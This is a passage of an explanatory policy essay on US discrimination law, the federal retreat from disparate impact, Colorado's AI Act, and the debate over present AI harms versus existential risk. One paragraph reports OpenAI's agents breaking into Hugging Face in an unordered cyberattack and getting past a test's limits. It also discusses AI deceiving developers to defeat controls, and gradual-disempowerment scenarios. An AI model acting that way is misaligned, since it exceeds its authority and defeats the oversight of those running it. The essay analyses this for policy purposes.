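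### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, color, sex, national origin or religion. A worker can prove a violation by showing either that the employer meant to discriminate or that a practice had an unjustified unequal effect.

Lawyers call intentional discrimination disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case under a companion law on age discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Explicit age limits like these make intent plain. Intent is much harder to find when a program learns from old hiring records that people from certain ZIP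 codes rarely got the job, and those ZIP codes correlate with race.

Disparate impact covers that second situation. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where a power company required high school diplomas and test scores for jobs that people could do well without them. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice falls harder on a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative that would have served it as well.

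Federal agencies published a rule of thumb for the worker's first step in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, they generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to a company, and its screening software selects 120 of the men and 90 of the women:

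- men: 120 ÷ 200 = 60 percent
- women: 90 ÷ 200 = 45 percent
- ratio: 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75

The ratio is below 0.8, so the software fails. To pass, it would have had to select at least 48 percent of the women (0.8 × 60 percent), or 96 instead of 90.

The rule is only a rough guide. If the software picks 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the rates and the ratio stay the same, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in three. With 200 applicants of each sex and the same rates, it would do so about three times in a thousand. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance.

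A failed test doesn't show that the software is making mistakes, either. If 80 percent of the applicants in one group can do a job and 60 percent in another can, perhaps because the second group had worse schools, software that made no mistakes would select exactly those people. Its ratio would be 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75 again, and the employer would have to rely on the business-necessity defense. To equalize the selection rates instead, the employer would have to reject some people who could do the job or accept some who couldn't. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, cites research that found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which cannot hold at the same time.

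Housing and lending law contain the same two ideas, but in different places. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. HUD, the federal housing department, lists the protected traits as race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. HUD's 2013 rule set out how to prove disparate impact, and in 2015 the Supreme Court affirmed that people can bring such claims under the act. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating. In lending law, disparate impact was called the "effects test" and came from a 1977 federal regulation.

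Civil-rights laws have no minimum number of victims. A single rejected applicant can bring a disparate-treatment case, and the laws apply to a hiring program built on a simple spreadsheet as much as to a frontier model. They mostly bind employers, landlords and lenders, while SB 53 binds model developers.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The administration argues that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforces by race and sex to avoid lawsuits. This worry has some basis, because the quickest way for the invented company above to pass the four-fifths test would be to select six more women because they are women, which would be disparate treatment.

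Defenders of the doctrine answer that the employer can comply with the law by showing that the software predicts good work or by switching to something that does. They also point out that software has no intentions. If the law covers only intentional discrimination, an employer who never checks what a program does is fairly safe from liability.

For jobs, the retreat has mostly been in enforcement. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* explains that the EEOC's current enforcement plan puts disparate treatment first and shifts the agency away from disparate impact. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency has committed to examining AI in recruitment, but that the president's order makes it difficult to act on technology that discriminates unintentionally.

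The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines. It has sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, National Law Review reports, but the EEOC had not issued the rule by early December. A companion proposal to drop the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements, listed in Constangy's *The Big Ten*, may matter more in practice, because nobody can calculate a selection rate without records of who applied and whom the employer selected.

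In July 2026 the agency's commissioners also voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports on race and sex that companies with at least 100 employees have filed since 1966. The chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination" (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency would lose an important tool for spotting patterns.

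Lending law has changed more. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective July 21, that expressly eliminates the effects test (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement of fair-lending law (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). NCLC, a consumer-law group, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule discards fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

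In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations for housing. It would not replace them and would leave the standard to the courts, according to *Memo to Members* from NLIHC, a housing coalition. The Justice Department had already removed its own disparate-impact provisions under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, including most police departments. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* dates that final rule to December 9, 2025.

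An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so which protections survive depends on their legal source. A job applicant has the strongest protection, because disparate impact is in the text of Title VII and individuals can still sue after filing a complaint with the EEOC. A tenant can rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. A borrower has the weakest protection, because the clearest statement of the effects test was in the regulation that the CFPB has just rewritten. Even so, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns lenders that courts may not agree with the CFPB.

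### Colorado's AI Act and the AI Civil Rights Act

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected trait. It relied on other laws to determine what was unlawful. Developers of high-risk systems and companies that used them had to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from such discrimination. The companies using the systems also had to run risk-management programs and complete impact assessments. Anyone who received an unfavorable decision could ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal to a human where feasible.

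The act never took effect in that form. Polis had doubts when he signed it, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the act itself discriminated, because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity.

In May 2026 the Colorado legislature replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. Companies will still have to tell people when an automated system plays a material part in an important decision, and give anyone who is turned down an explanation and a way to challenge the result. But the law no longer makes companies prevent discrimination, so people who learn of a decision will have to rely on older civil-rights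 law to contest it as discriminatory.

According to *Mapping AI Policy*, Illinois enacted a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, California issued regulations on automated employment systems, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's.

In Congress, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024 and again in December 2025. It would prohibit companies from using algorithms that cause a disparate impact in important decisions about people's lives. Its list of decisions is longer than Colorado's and includes criminal justice as well as jobs, housing, credit and government benefits. Developers would need independent audits before and after release, and individuals could sue. The bill would give disparate impact a new statutory basis while federal agencies are removing it from their regulations. Neither chamber has passed it, and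 if it expires when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it would have to be introduced again.

### Three cases that test the definitions

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the figures didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If no answer came within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. Using MiDAS, the state accused about 40,000 people of fraud. When the agency later reviewed some 22,000 of the fully automated findings, it found that 93 percent were wrong.

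The harm MiDAS caused was not a catastrophe under SB 53. Many more than 50 people suffered, but the act counts only deaths, serious injuries and property losses above $1 billion, and Michigan settled the main lawsuit for $20 million. MiDAS was also simple rule-based software, far less advanced than the frontier models the act covers.

Discrimination law does not fit well either, because MiDAS accused people because of mismatched records, not race or sex. A group could have had a disparate-impact claim if MiDAS had falsely accused its members more often, but a system that wrongly accuses everyone at the same rate has a ratio of 1.0 and passes the four-fifths test. The claimants instead argued that the state had taken their property without due process, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court let them seek damages. MiDAS was therefore a civil-rights harm in the broad sense, since it denied people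 a constitutional right, but it was not algorithmic discrimination, so a law that defines AI's present harms only as discrimination would not cover it. The right to an explanation and a human appeal in Colorado's original act would have helped these people more than the act's ban on bias.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry surveillance image to his old driver's license photo. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. A month before the arrest, a federal study had found that many such programs falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones.

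Most people would probably call this discrimination, but the main statutes hardly apply. Title VII covers jobs, and the other two laws cover housing and credit. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires proof of intent. The Justice Department's Title VI regulations used to prohibit police practices with discriminatory effects, but a 2001 Supreme Court decision barred individuals from suing under them, and the department has now removed those provisions. Colorado's 2024 act did not include policing among the decisions it covered. Williams sued mainly over an arrest without probable cause, and in 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. Of the laws and bills described here, Markey's would fit the case best. Even under that bill, one wrongful arrest would not prove a disparate impact, because a court would need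 error rates for different groups.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face comes much closer to the definition of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered and got past the limits of the test OpenAI was running. Those are two of the three pathways in SB 53. But nobody died, and the property damage would have had to exceed $1 billion to qualify. A lawyer for the state could still argue that the episode revealed a catastrophic risk, because the definition covers harm that has not happened yet. Hundreds of agents that can break into a software company might also be able to break into a hospital network.

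It is less clear that SB 53 would require OpenAI to report such an event. The act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm. Loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behavior that a test was designed to bring out. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exclusion might not apply. But the state would still have to show that the agents had deceived the company and not merely got around its controls. The amended RAISE Act has the same four categories, and Anthropic kept the injury condition for loss of control in its June framework.

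Discrimination law does not apply to the break-in, because the agents did not treat anyone worse over a protected trait. A larger attack of the same kind could meet California's definition of a catastrophe if it destroyed enough property. MiDAS would not have met that definition even if it had wrongly accused four million people and taken billions of dollars from them, because each accusation would have been a separate decision and SB 53 does not cover the software that made it.

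## The argument that AI policy must cover both kinds of harm

In a speech at the US embassy in London on November 1, 2023, the day before she joined an international summit on AI safety, Kamala Harris made the best-known argument for dealing with both kinds of harm. The argument takes up only a few sentences of the sixteen-minute speech, so a critic has to fill in some of the steps before testing them.

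### Harris's speech in London

In the White House's transcript, Harris first described the large dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks "at a scale beyond anything we have seen before" and AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger "the lives of millions". She said people often call these threats existential because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". That description conflates catastrophic and existential risks. She did not mention loss of control, which many members of Congress came to fear in 2026.

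She then turned to threats that were "currently causing harm" and that, to many people, "also feel existential". She gave four examples and asked of each whether it was not existential for somebody:

- a senior who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm;
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs;
- a young father who goes to prison wrongly because of biased facial recognition;
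- people around the world who cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-enabled disinformation, which she suggested was existential for democracy.

She concluded that to define AI safety, "we must consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

Harris did not name any real cases. The young father resembles Robert Williams in Detroit, although the police released Williams after about 30 hours. The father's case is the only one of her examples that is clearly about discrimination. The healthcare algorithm is faulty rather than biased, much like Michigan's MiDAS. The deepfakes are one person's abuse of another, and disinformation harms the general public. So even a strong civil-rights law would cover only part of what she wanted AI safety to include.

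The White House press release *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future* highlighted that Vice President Harris had "defined AI safety" and listed a *New York Times* headline about existential harm that was "Already Here". Colwell, writing in the *Spectator*, thought she had hurried past the possibility that AI could kill everyone. He had a point about proportion, because she gave the danger to humanity about two sentences.

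Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Threats to humanity as a whole demand government action.
2. Some of the harms that AI already causes are grave for the people who suffer them.
3. The gravity of a harm to its victim is a reason for the government to act on it.
4. AI safety policy must therefore deal with both.

Harris talked about cyberattacks and bioweapons, which need only a malicious person with a capable tool, so someone who thinks rogue AI is science fiction can still accept her starting point. Skeptics usually attack the idea that AI threatens humanity at all. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, for example, calls extinction from a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" and says it depends on dubious assumptions about technology and society.

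Nobody seriously denies that AI has already hurt people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents, though that count includes near misses and car crashes and does not show how badly anyone suffered. Michigan's 93 percent error rate is better evidence. But Harris chose severe cases, and much discrimination is not severe for the individual victim. A Facebook user who never saw a particular housing advertisement may have lost nothing, but civil-rights law still covers that user because it counts unequal treatment as wrong even when the loss is small. An argument based on severity excludes such cases, and Harris would have needed a further premise about equality to include them.

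Harris also moves too quickly from the gravity of a harm to the need for government action. Nobody expects Congress to do anything when a man's wife leaves him, though he may suffer more than a man who loses his health plan. The condition missing from her argument is fault, which is present in her own examples of a faulty algorithm, an abusive partner and a wrongful imprisonment. A more defensible premise would be that the government has reason to act on a grave harm when somebody is at fault and officials can prevent it at a reasonable cost. With that premise the argument works, and it is hard to see who would reject the conclusion that government should do something about both kinds of harm.

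The conclusion also applies the name "AI safety" to both kinds of harm, but one could agree that both need attention and still reserve the name for catastrophes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a usage close to Harris's, on which the field has no sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms, and insists that the dispute is not merely semantic. The dispute clearly has practical effects in government. Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same speech, and the meaning of "safety" affects what such a body tests and whom it hires.

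### What a single regime would need

Harris called for new legislation but also said that existing laws on matters such as privacy and consumer protection "are enforceable and currently apply to AI companies". She did not argue that one set of rules should cover everything. The measures she listed were mixed: developers would have to give the government their safety test results, federal agencies would get requirements for their own use of AI, 30 countries had joined a commitment on military AI, and ten foundations had pledged $200 million. The "false choice" she rejected was between protecting the public and advancing innovation, not between addressing one kind of harm and the other.

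Government can be responsible for addressing both kinds of harm without putting them under one regime, just as a city can put out fires and inspect restaurants through separate departments. To establish that one regime must address both, Harris would have had to show that the same companies can prevent both kinds of harm and that one enforcing body would work at least as well as two. The first claim looks doubtful, since SB 53 and the discrimination statutes mostly bind different companies. The second depends on whether the same legal tools suit both purposes.

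She would also have had to explain why a joint body would not neglect one of its two jobs. An agency that spends its year on bioweapons may have nobody free to look at mortgage software, and after a scandal over wrongful arrests, it could neglect bioweapons instead.

### Two senses of "existential"

Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires both crushing severity and near-universal scope. Harris kept the severity requirement but dropped the scope requirement. Losing health coverage can be crushing for one man, since it may kill him. A column in The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper, complained that she "abuses the term to include personal hardships".

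The complaint does not defeat Harris's argument, because none of the premises above contains the word "existential". She introduced the present harms as "additional threats that also demand our action" and said only that they *feel* existential. She could have said "devastating" instead without changing any of the premises. The complaint would succeed if she had argued that existential threats demand government action, that losing a health plan is existential for the man who loses it, and that the government must therefore act, because the word would then change its meaning partway through the argument.

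Without the word "existential," though, she no longer suggests that the two harms rank equally. When she asks "Is that not existential for him?", she invites the listener to treat a cancelled health plan as comparable to the end of humanity and to give them similar effort. Her premises support only giving each of them some effort, which is a much weaker claim and probably the one she needed.

The democracy example is different because an institution can literally cease to exist. If disinformation permanently destroyed democracy everywhere, the result might meet Bostrom's definition, which does not require extinction. The collapse of democracy in one country would not meet it if the people there could later restore it.

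Harris was not the first to use the word this way. Earlier in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton had said on CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who studies AI's harms to marginalized people, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In an interview carried by Fast Company Middle East, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, found it "stunning" that anybody would say this of harms that fall most heavily on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. Hinton was right if he meant extinction, but Whittaker took him to be judging whose suffering counts. The word can carry both meanings, so his remark was easy to take that way.

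In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Belshaw quotes Whittaker as saying that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until then. Anyone who proposes to leave present harms alone until the question of extinction is clearer has to answer this argument. It has less force against someone who would act on both kinds of harm but spend more on preventing extinction. Extinction would kill poor people too, and a person who wants to prevent it for that reason is counting everyone equally.

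### A certain harm to a few and a small risk to everyone

Even if policy should cover both kinds of harm, policymakers still have to decide how much to devote to each. An obvious reason to treat extinction differently is that it is irreversible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that existential risks need prevention because "learning from failure becomes impossible by definition". By contrast, Michigan discovered how bad its software was by reviewing old cases, and Detroit changed its arrest policy after Williams sued. People were harmed in both places, but the institutions survived and could do better. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to act early on existential risks, before the evidence is strong, though it doesn't determine how much to spend on them.

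A catastrophe would be larger in scale but is less probable than harm that is already happening. Many writers choose between them by urgency. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should be dealt with first, partly because researchers have limited resources. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the European civil-society group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing only on superintelligence while existing models already need governing. Neither does much to weigh scale against probability. Philosophers have done this more exactly, usually with invented cases in which the numbers are known.

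Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can fund only one of two projects. The first is a treatment for ten patients who will certainly die without it and almost certainly live with it. The second is AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation (100 million × 0.0000005), compared with ten for the treatment.

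Curran thinks Arthur should treat the patients, and defends this with a case about a train. A driverless train is heading for an unconscious man, and a bystander can stop it by pulling a lever, which will make all the passengers late. Most people think she must pull the lever no matter how many passengers there are. It seems that many small complaints do not together outweigh one very large one, perhaps because no single person experiences the total. If Arthur compares people one at a time, each patient stands to gain nearly a whole life, while each citizen would get a five-in-ten-million better chance of keeping theirs.

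Some moral theories allow weaker complaints to add up and outweigh a stronger one if they are close enough to it in strength, so that saving ten people from quadriplegia can outweigh saving one from death. Curran argues that tiny risks are not close enough. In another of her cases, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a very small chance that a car will kill him, but it would plainly be wrong not to cross. Harry may not weigh his tiny risk against the child's probable death, and on Curran's view the 100 million citizens likewise may not weigh theirs against the deaths of the ten patients.

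Someone could reply that the 50 citizens' deaths would be real. Curran answers that they would be real if each citizen ran a separate risk, as drivers do, but a catastrophe kills everyone or no one. There is a 99.99995 percent chance that Arthur's research would make no difference to anybody, so he can't tell the ten patients that 50 other people would have died if he had saved them.

Curran's argument is the best philosophical support for giving priority to harms that are sure to happen to a few people, but it applies to small reductions in risk. She directs it at projects meant to benefit people in the very far future, whose odds she thinks nobody can change by much. AI policy may be able to reduce risk by more. Suppose that Evan Hubinger is right to put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, and that a law could halve it. The law would then lower each living person's risk of death by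 at least five percentage points. Harry would surely be free to stay on his side of the road if crossing carried a one-in-twenty chance of death.

The best reply for the other side relies on cost-benefit analysis and as little philosophy as possible. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they use published estimates to put the chance of one from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17 percent or more over a century. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

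They then consider a set of precautions, such as vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and AI safety research, which would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Because such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, the sum runs as follows:

- 0.1 × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points off each American's risk of death
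- 0.055 percent of 330 million people = 181,500 lives saved in expectation
- 181,500 × $7 million, the Transportation Department's lowest value for a statistical life ≈ $1.27 trillion
- the same sum discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years ≈ $646 billion

The benefits of preventing catastrophes exceed the costs, and about 80 percent of the benefits go to Americans who are already alive. So the case for prevention does not depend on caring about people who don't yet exist, and a voter who finds Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives absurd can still support it.

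The weak point is the estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley base on judgment, not data. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the whole program's costs would exceed its benefits on these values. AI research and governance are a small part of the program, at up to $10 billion. On the same values, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but whether the spending would achieve it is still a guess.

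*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, describes another defense of acting on small probabilities, from Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet nobody calls a driver a fanatic for wearing a seatbelt. The example shows that tiny risks can be worth acting on, but it does not answer Curran, because wearing a seatbelt takes nothing from a person who is about to die.

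Shulman and Thornley do not answer her either, since they add up small reductions in risk across millions of people, which she forbids. But their figures show how much the size of the reduction matters. The research in Arthur's case is worth about $6 to each citizen at the Transportation Department's main value of $11.8 million per statistical life. A person who has wrongly lost a job has a far stronger complaint than somebody who stands to lose $6. The precautions that Shulman and Thornley describe would be worth about $6,500 to each American at the same value, before discounting, which is comparable to what some victims of a biased or faulty decision lose. The comparison is rough, since dollar figures leave out the insult of being turned down because of one's race, but it suggests that neither kind of harm always takes priority.

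A legislator will also rarely face Arthur's choice. If Congress requires an insurer to check its software, the insurer pays most of the cost, and the government's budget for testing frontier models barely shrinks. The two concerns compete mainly for the time of legislators and officials and for public attention. The claim that talk of extinction uses up that attention (the distraction hypothesis) can be tested against evidence.

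### Whether present harms make a catastrophe more likely

This weighing would matter less if reducing today's harms also reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Noema's essay suggests that researchers can lower existential risk by working on "tangible and pressing challenges" without making extinction a global priority.

Kasirzadeh (2024) develops the idea most fully in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which she calls *decisive*, the effects of a single superintelligent system spread everywhere and cause one abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. In the *accumulative* alternative, many ordinary AI systems cause smaller disruptions, each damaging one part of society, and the damage compounds where those parts depend on each other. This gradually weakens economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that a healthier society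 would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates it with a story set in 2040 that she calls the perfect storm MISTER, short for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then deepfakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hijack. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe anything they read cannot cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization collapses.

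The link between civil rights and catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario is the R, which stands for rights infringement. She includes discriminatory profiling in this category and says that it makes inequality worse. But when the power fails in her scenario, the cyberattack, weak markets and distrust cause nearly all of the damage. Discrimination is part of the background, and the outcome would be much the same without it. Kasirzadeh also notes that not every social risk has existential implications.

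She also considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which spread from one region to disrupt the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since economies and supply chains recovered.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios like this one every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". People who see jobs disappearing and elections going wrong usually organize, and governments respond, sometimes badly. The reaction in Congress after Jacob Coxon's resignation supports his objection, whatever comes of it. Kasirzadeh does allow for local recoveries, but she supposes that each disruption leaves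 society less able to manage the next. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and she says the hypothesis still needs computer simulations and better ways to identify the point at which disruptions become dangerous.

Jedlička makes the same complaint about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, which describes a scenario where people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over their roles. That paper traces the idea of a slow catastrophe back to Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that near-term choices might determine whether humanity ends up on such a path. The scenario requires AI that outperforms human experts in many fields, but it could happen without any discrimination.

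A more cautious version of the causal argument is that present-day AI makes other disasters more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk factor may not threaten humanity's future by itself, but it raises the chance that something else will, or makes people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. The paper traces several routes from current AI to such outcomes, and in each the early steps have much better support than the last one.

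| Route | What Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen document | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | AI surveillance has spread faster, and to more kinds of government, than experts had realized | A repressive government uses it to stay in power permanently |
| Social media | Recommendation systems amplify emotional content; Covid misinformation spread widely online | A divided public turns a survivable pandemic or climate crisis into an existential one |
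| Rivalry between states | Official US and Chinese documents treat leadership in AI as a national goal | Rivalry leads to nuclear war, or to careless development of very powerful AI |
| Engineered pathogens | AI can solve hard problems in molecular biology, such as protein folding | Somebody uses it to cause a pandemic that threatens humanity |
| Energy use | By one estimate, training a single language model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide | AI's emissions decide whether climate change becomes existential |

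Some of these routes look more plausible than they did in 2022. The paper called AI-assisted pathogens "admittedly speculative", and the US government now treats them as a risk to test for. It also warned that competition might discourage safety precautions, and American officials have since cited the race with China as a reason not to slow down. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen try to compare the routes by counting how many dangers each one contributes to, though they warn that such conclusions are "speculative at best". By their count, rivalry between states contributes to five of six sources of existential risk, while surveillance, the route closest to civil rights, contributes to one, and they consider it less of a concern.

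None of the routes involves hiring, housing or lending. One could add a route in which an automated system wrongly accuses or rejects people, who then stop trusting the government and ignore its advice in a pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that a good response to a pandemic depends on public trust, but they don't examine whether algorithmic discrimination reduces that trust, or reduces it enough to matter. So the causal argument gives some support to rules on disinformation, surveillance and cybersecurity, but very little to rules on biased hiring software. A stronger argument for rules on hiring software is that discrimination is wrong even if it never causes a catastrophe.

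Part of the gap in the evidence exists because gradual harms are hard to record. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that an evaluator can copy and inspect one dangerous answer from a chatbot, while a slow change in thousands of users leaves no comparable record. If somebody becomes lonelier while using an AI assistant, the assistant may be causing the loneliness, the loneliness may be leading them to use it, or both. Li, Jiang and Liu want long-term studies of how people and institutions use AI, and they present their comparison with social media as a list of mechanisms to investigate, without assuming that repeated use does harm. They worry, reasonably, that regulators will neglect gradual harms because they are hard to see, but a harm that is hard to measure may also turn out to be small.

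Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of existential risk need different oversight. For decisive risks, she recommends central controls like those on nuclear proliferation, with international monitoring and strict rules for developing advanced AI. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for problems that could spread between banks. She would combine the two in a tiered framework. SB 53 could supply part of the central tier, but it covers only harm from a single incident, not the slow build-up that the sector bodies are supposed to detect.

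## Whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms

In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The view that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms is called the distraction hypothesis. Many critics of the AI industry and some people who run AI companies agree with it.

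The hypothesis has three versions, and each needs different evidence:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination, deepfakes or lost jobs.
- Legislators and officials spend time and money on extinction that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.
- AI companies benefit from talk of extinction because it steers regulators towards distant dangers and away from the products they sell now.

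One version of this claim can be true while the others are false. For example, a company could mislead a Senate committee without changing what voters worry about.

### The case that critics made in 2023

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the two main complaints that *Nature*'s editors had about doomsday talk. The editors thought it encouraged countries to race each other to develop AI, which brought companies investment and weakened the case for regulating them. They also thought it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Both complaints are about companies and governments, and neither depends on what the public worries about.

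The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the industry, wrote an article in *Scientific American* asking readers to focus on AI's real harms over "end-of-humanity hype". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the article as an example of the view that the extinction story diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies.

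Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, applied the argument to Chuck Schumer's work on AI in the Senate. She said that fear-mongering about future harms "can distract from the many things that we can do" now, and cited local bans on facial recognition as an example of rules that had worked. The emphasis on AI audits also disappointed her, because poorly funded auditors would have to police some of the world's richest companies. But that is an objection to audits as a regulatory tool, and it would apply equally to Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, which relies on independent audits to prevent discrimination.

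Few of the critics explained how the distraction would work, except in the *Noema* essay that called extinction from a rogue AI extremely unlikely. The essay argued that institutions, like people, have limited attention, and that people take cues from each other about what to notice, so a whole society can become preoccupied with one subject. This is plausible, but it leaves open which subjects would get less attention. The essay raised concerns about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, not biased software. A story about extinction could also interest someone who had never thought about AI and lead them to read one about hiring software.

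The philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that *Nature*'s editors had forgotten a basic rule of safety: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares them to the NASA officials who pressed for the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after engineers had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

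For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk a species should accept. Many leading AI researchers think the danger is far greater. Price concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who want to set the danger aside, and that *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to meet it.

Price's rule is a good answer to people who dismiss the risk of extinction, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis. Someone can agree that the risk deserves serious attention and still think it draws attention away from people whom mortgage software turns down. Price accepts that time and money are limited. He proposes that the same community work on short-term and long-term risks together, which he thinks would reduce inefficient specialization.

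### Three experiments on public concern

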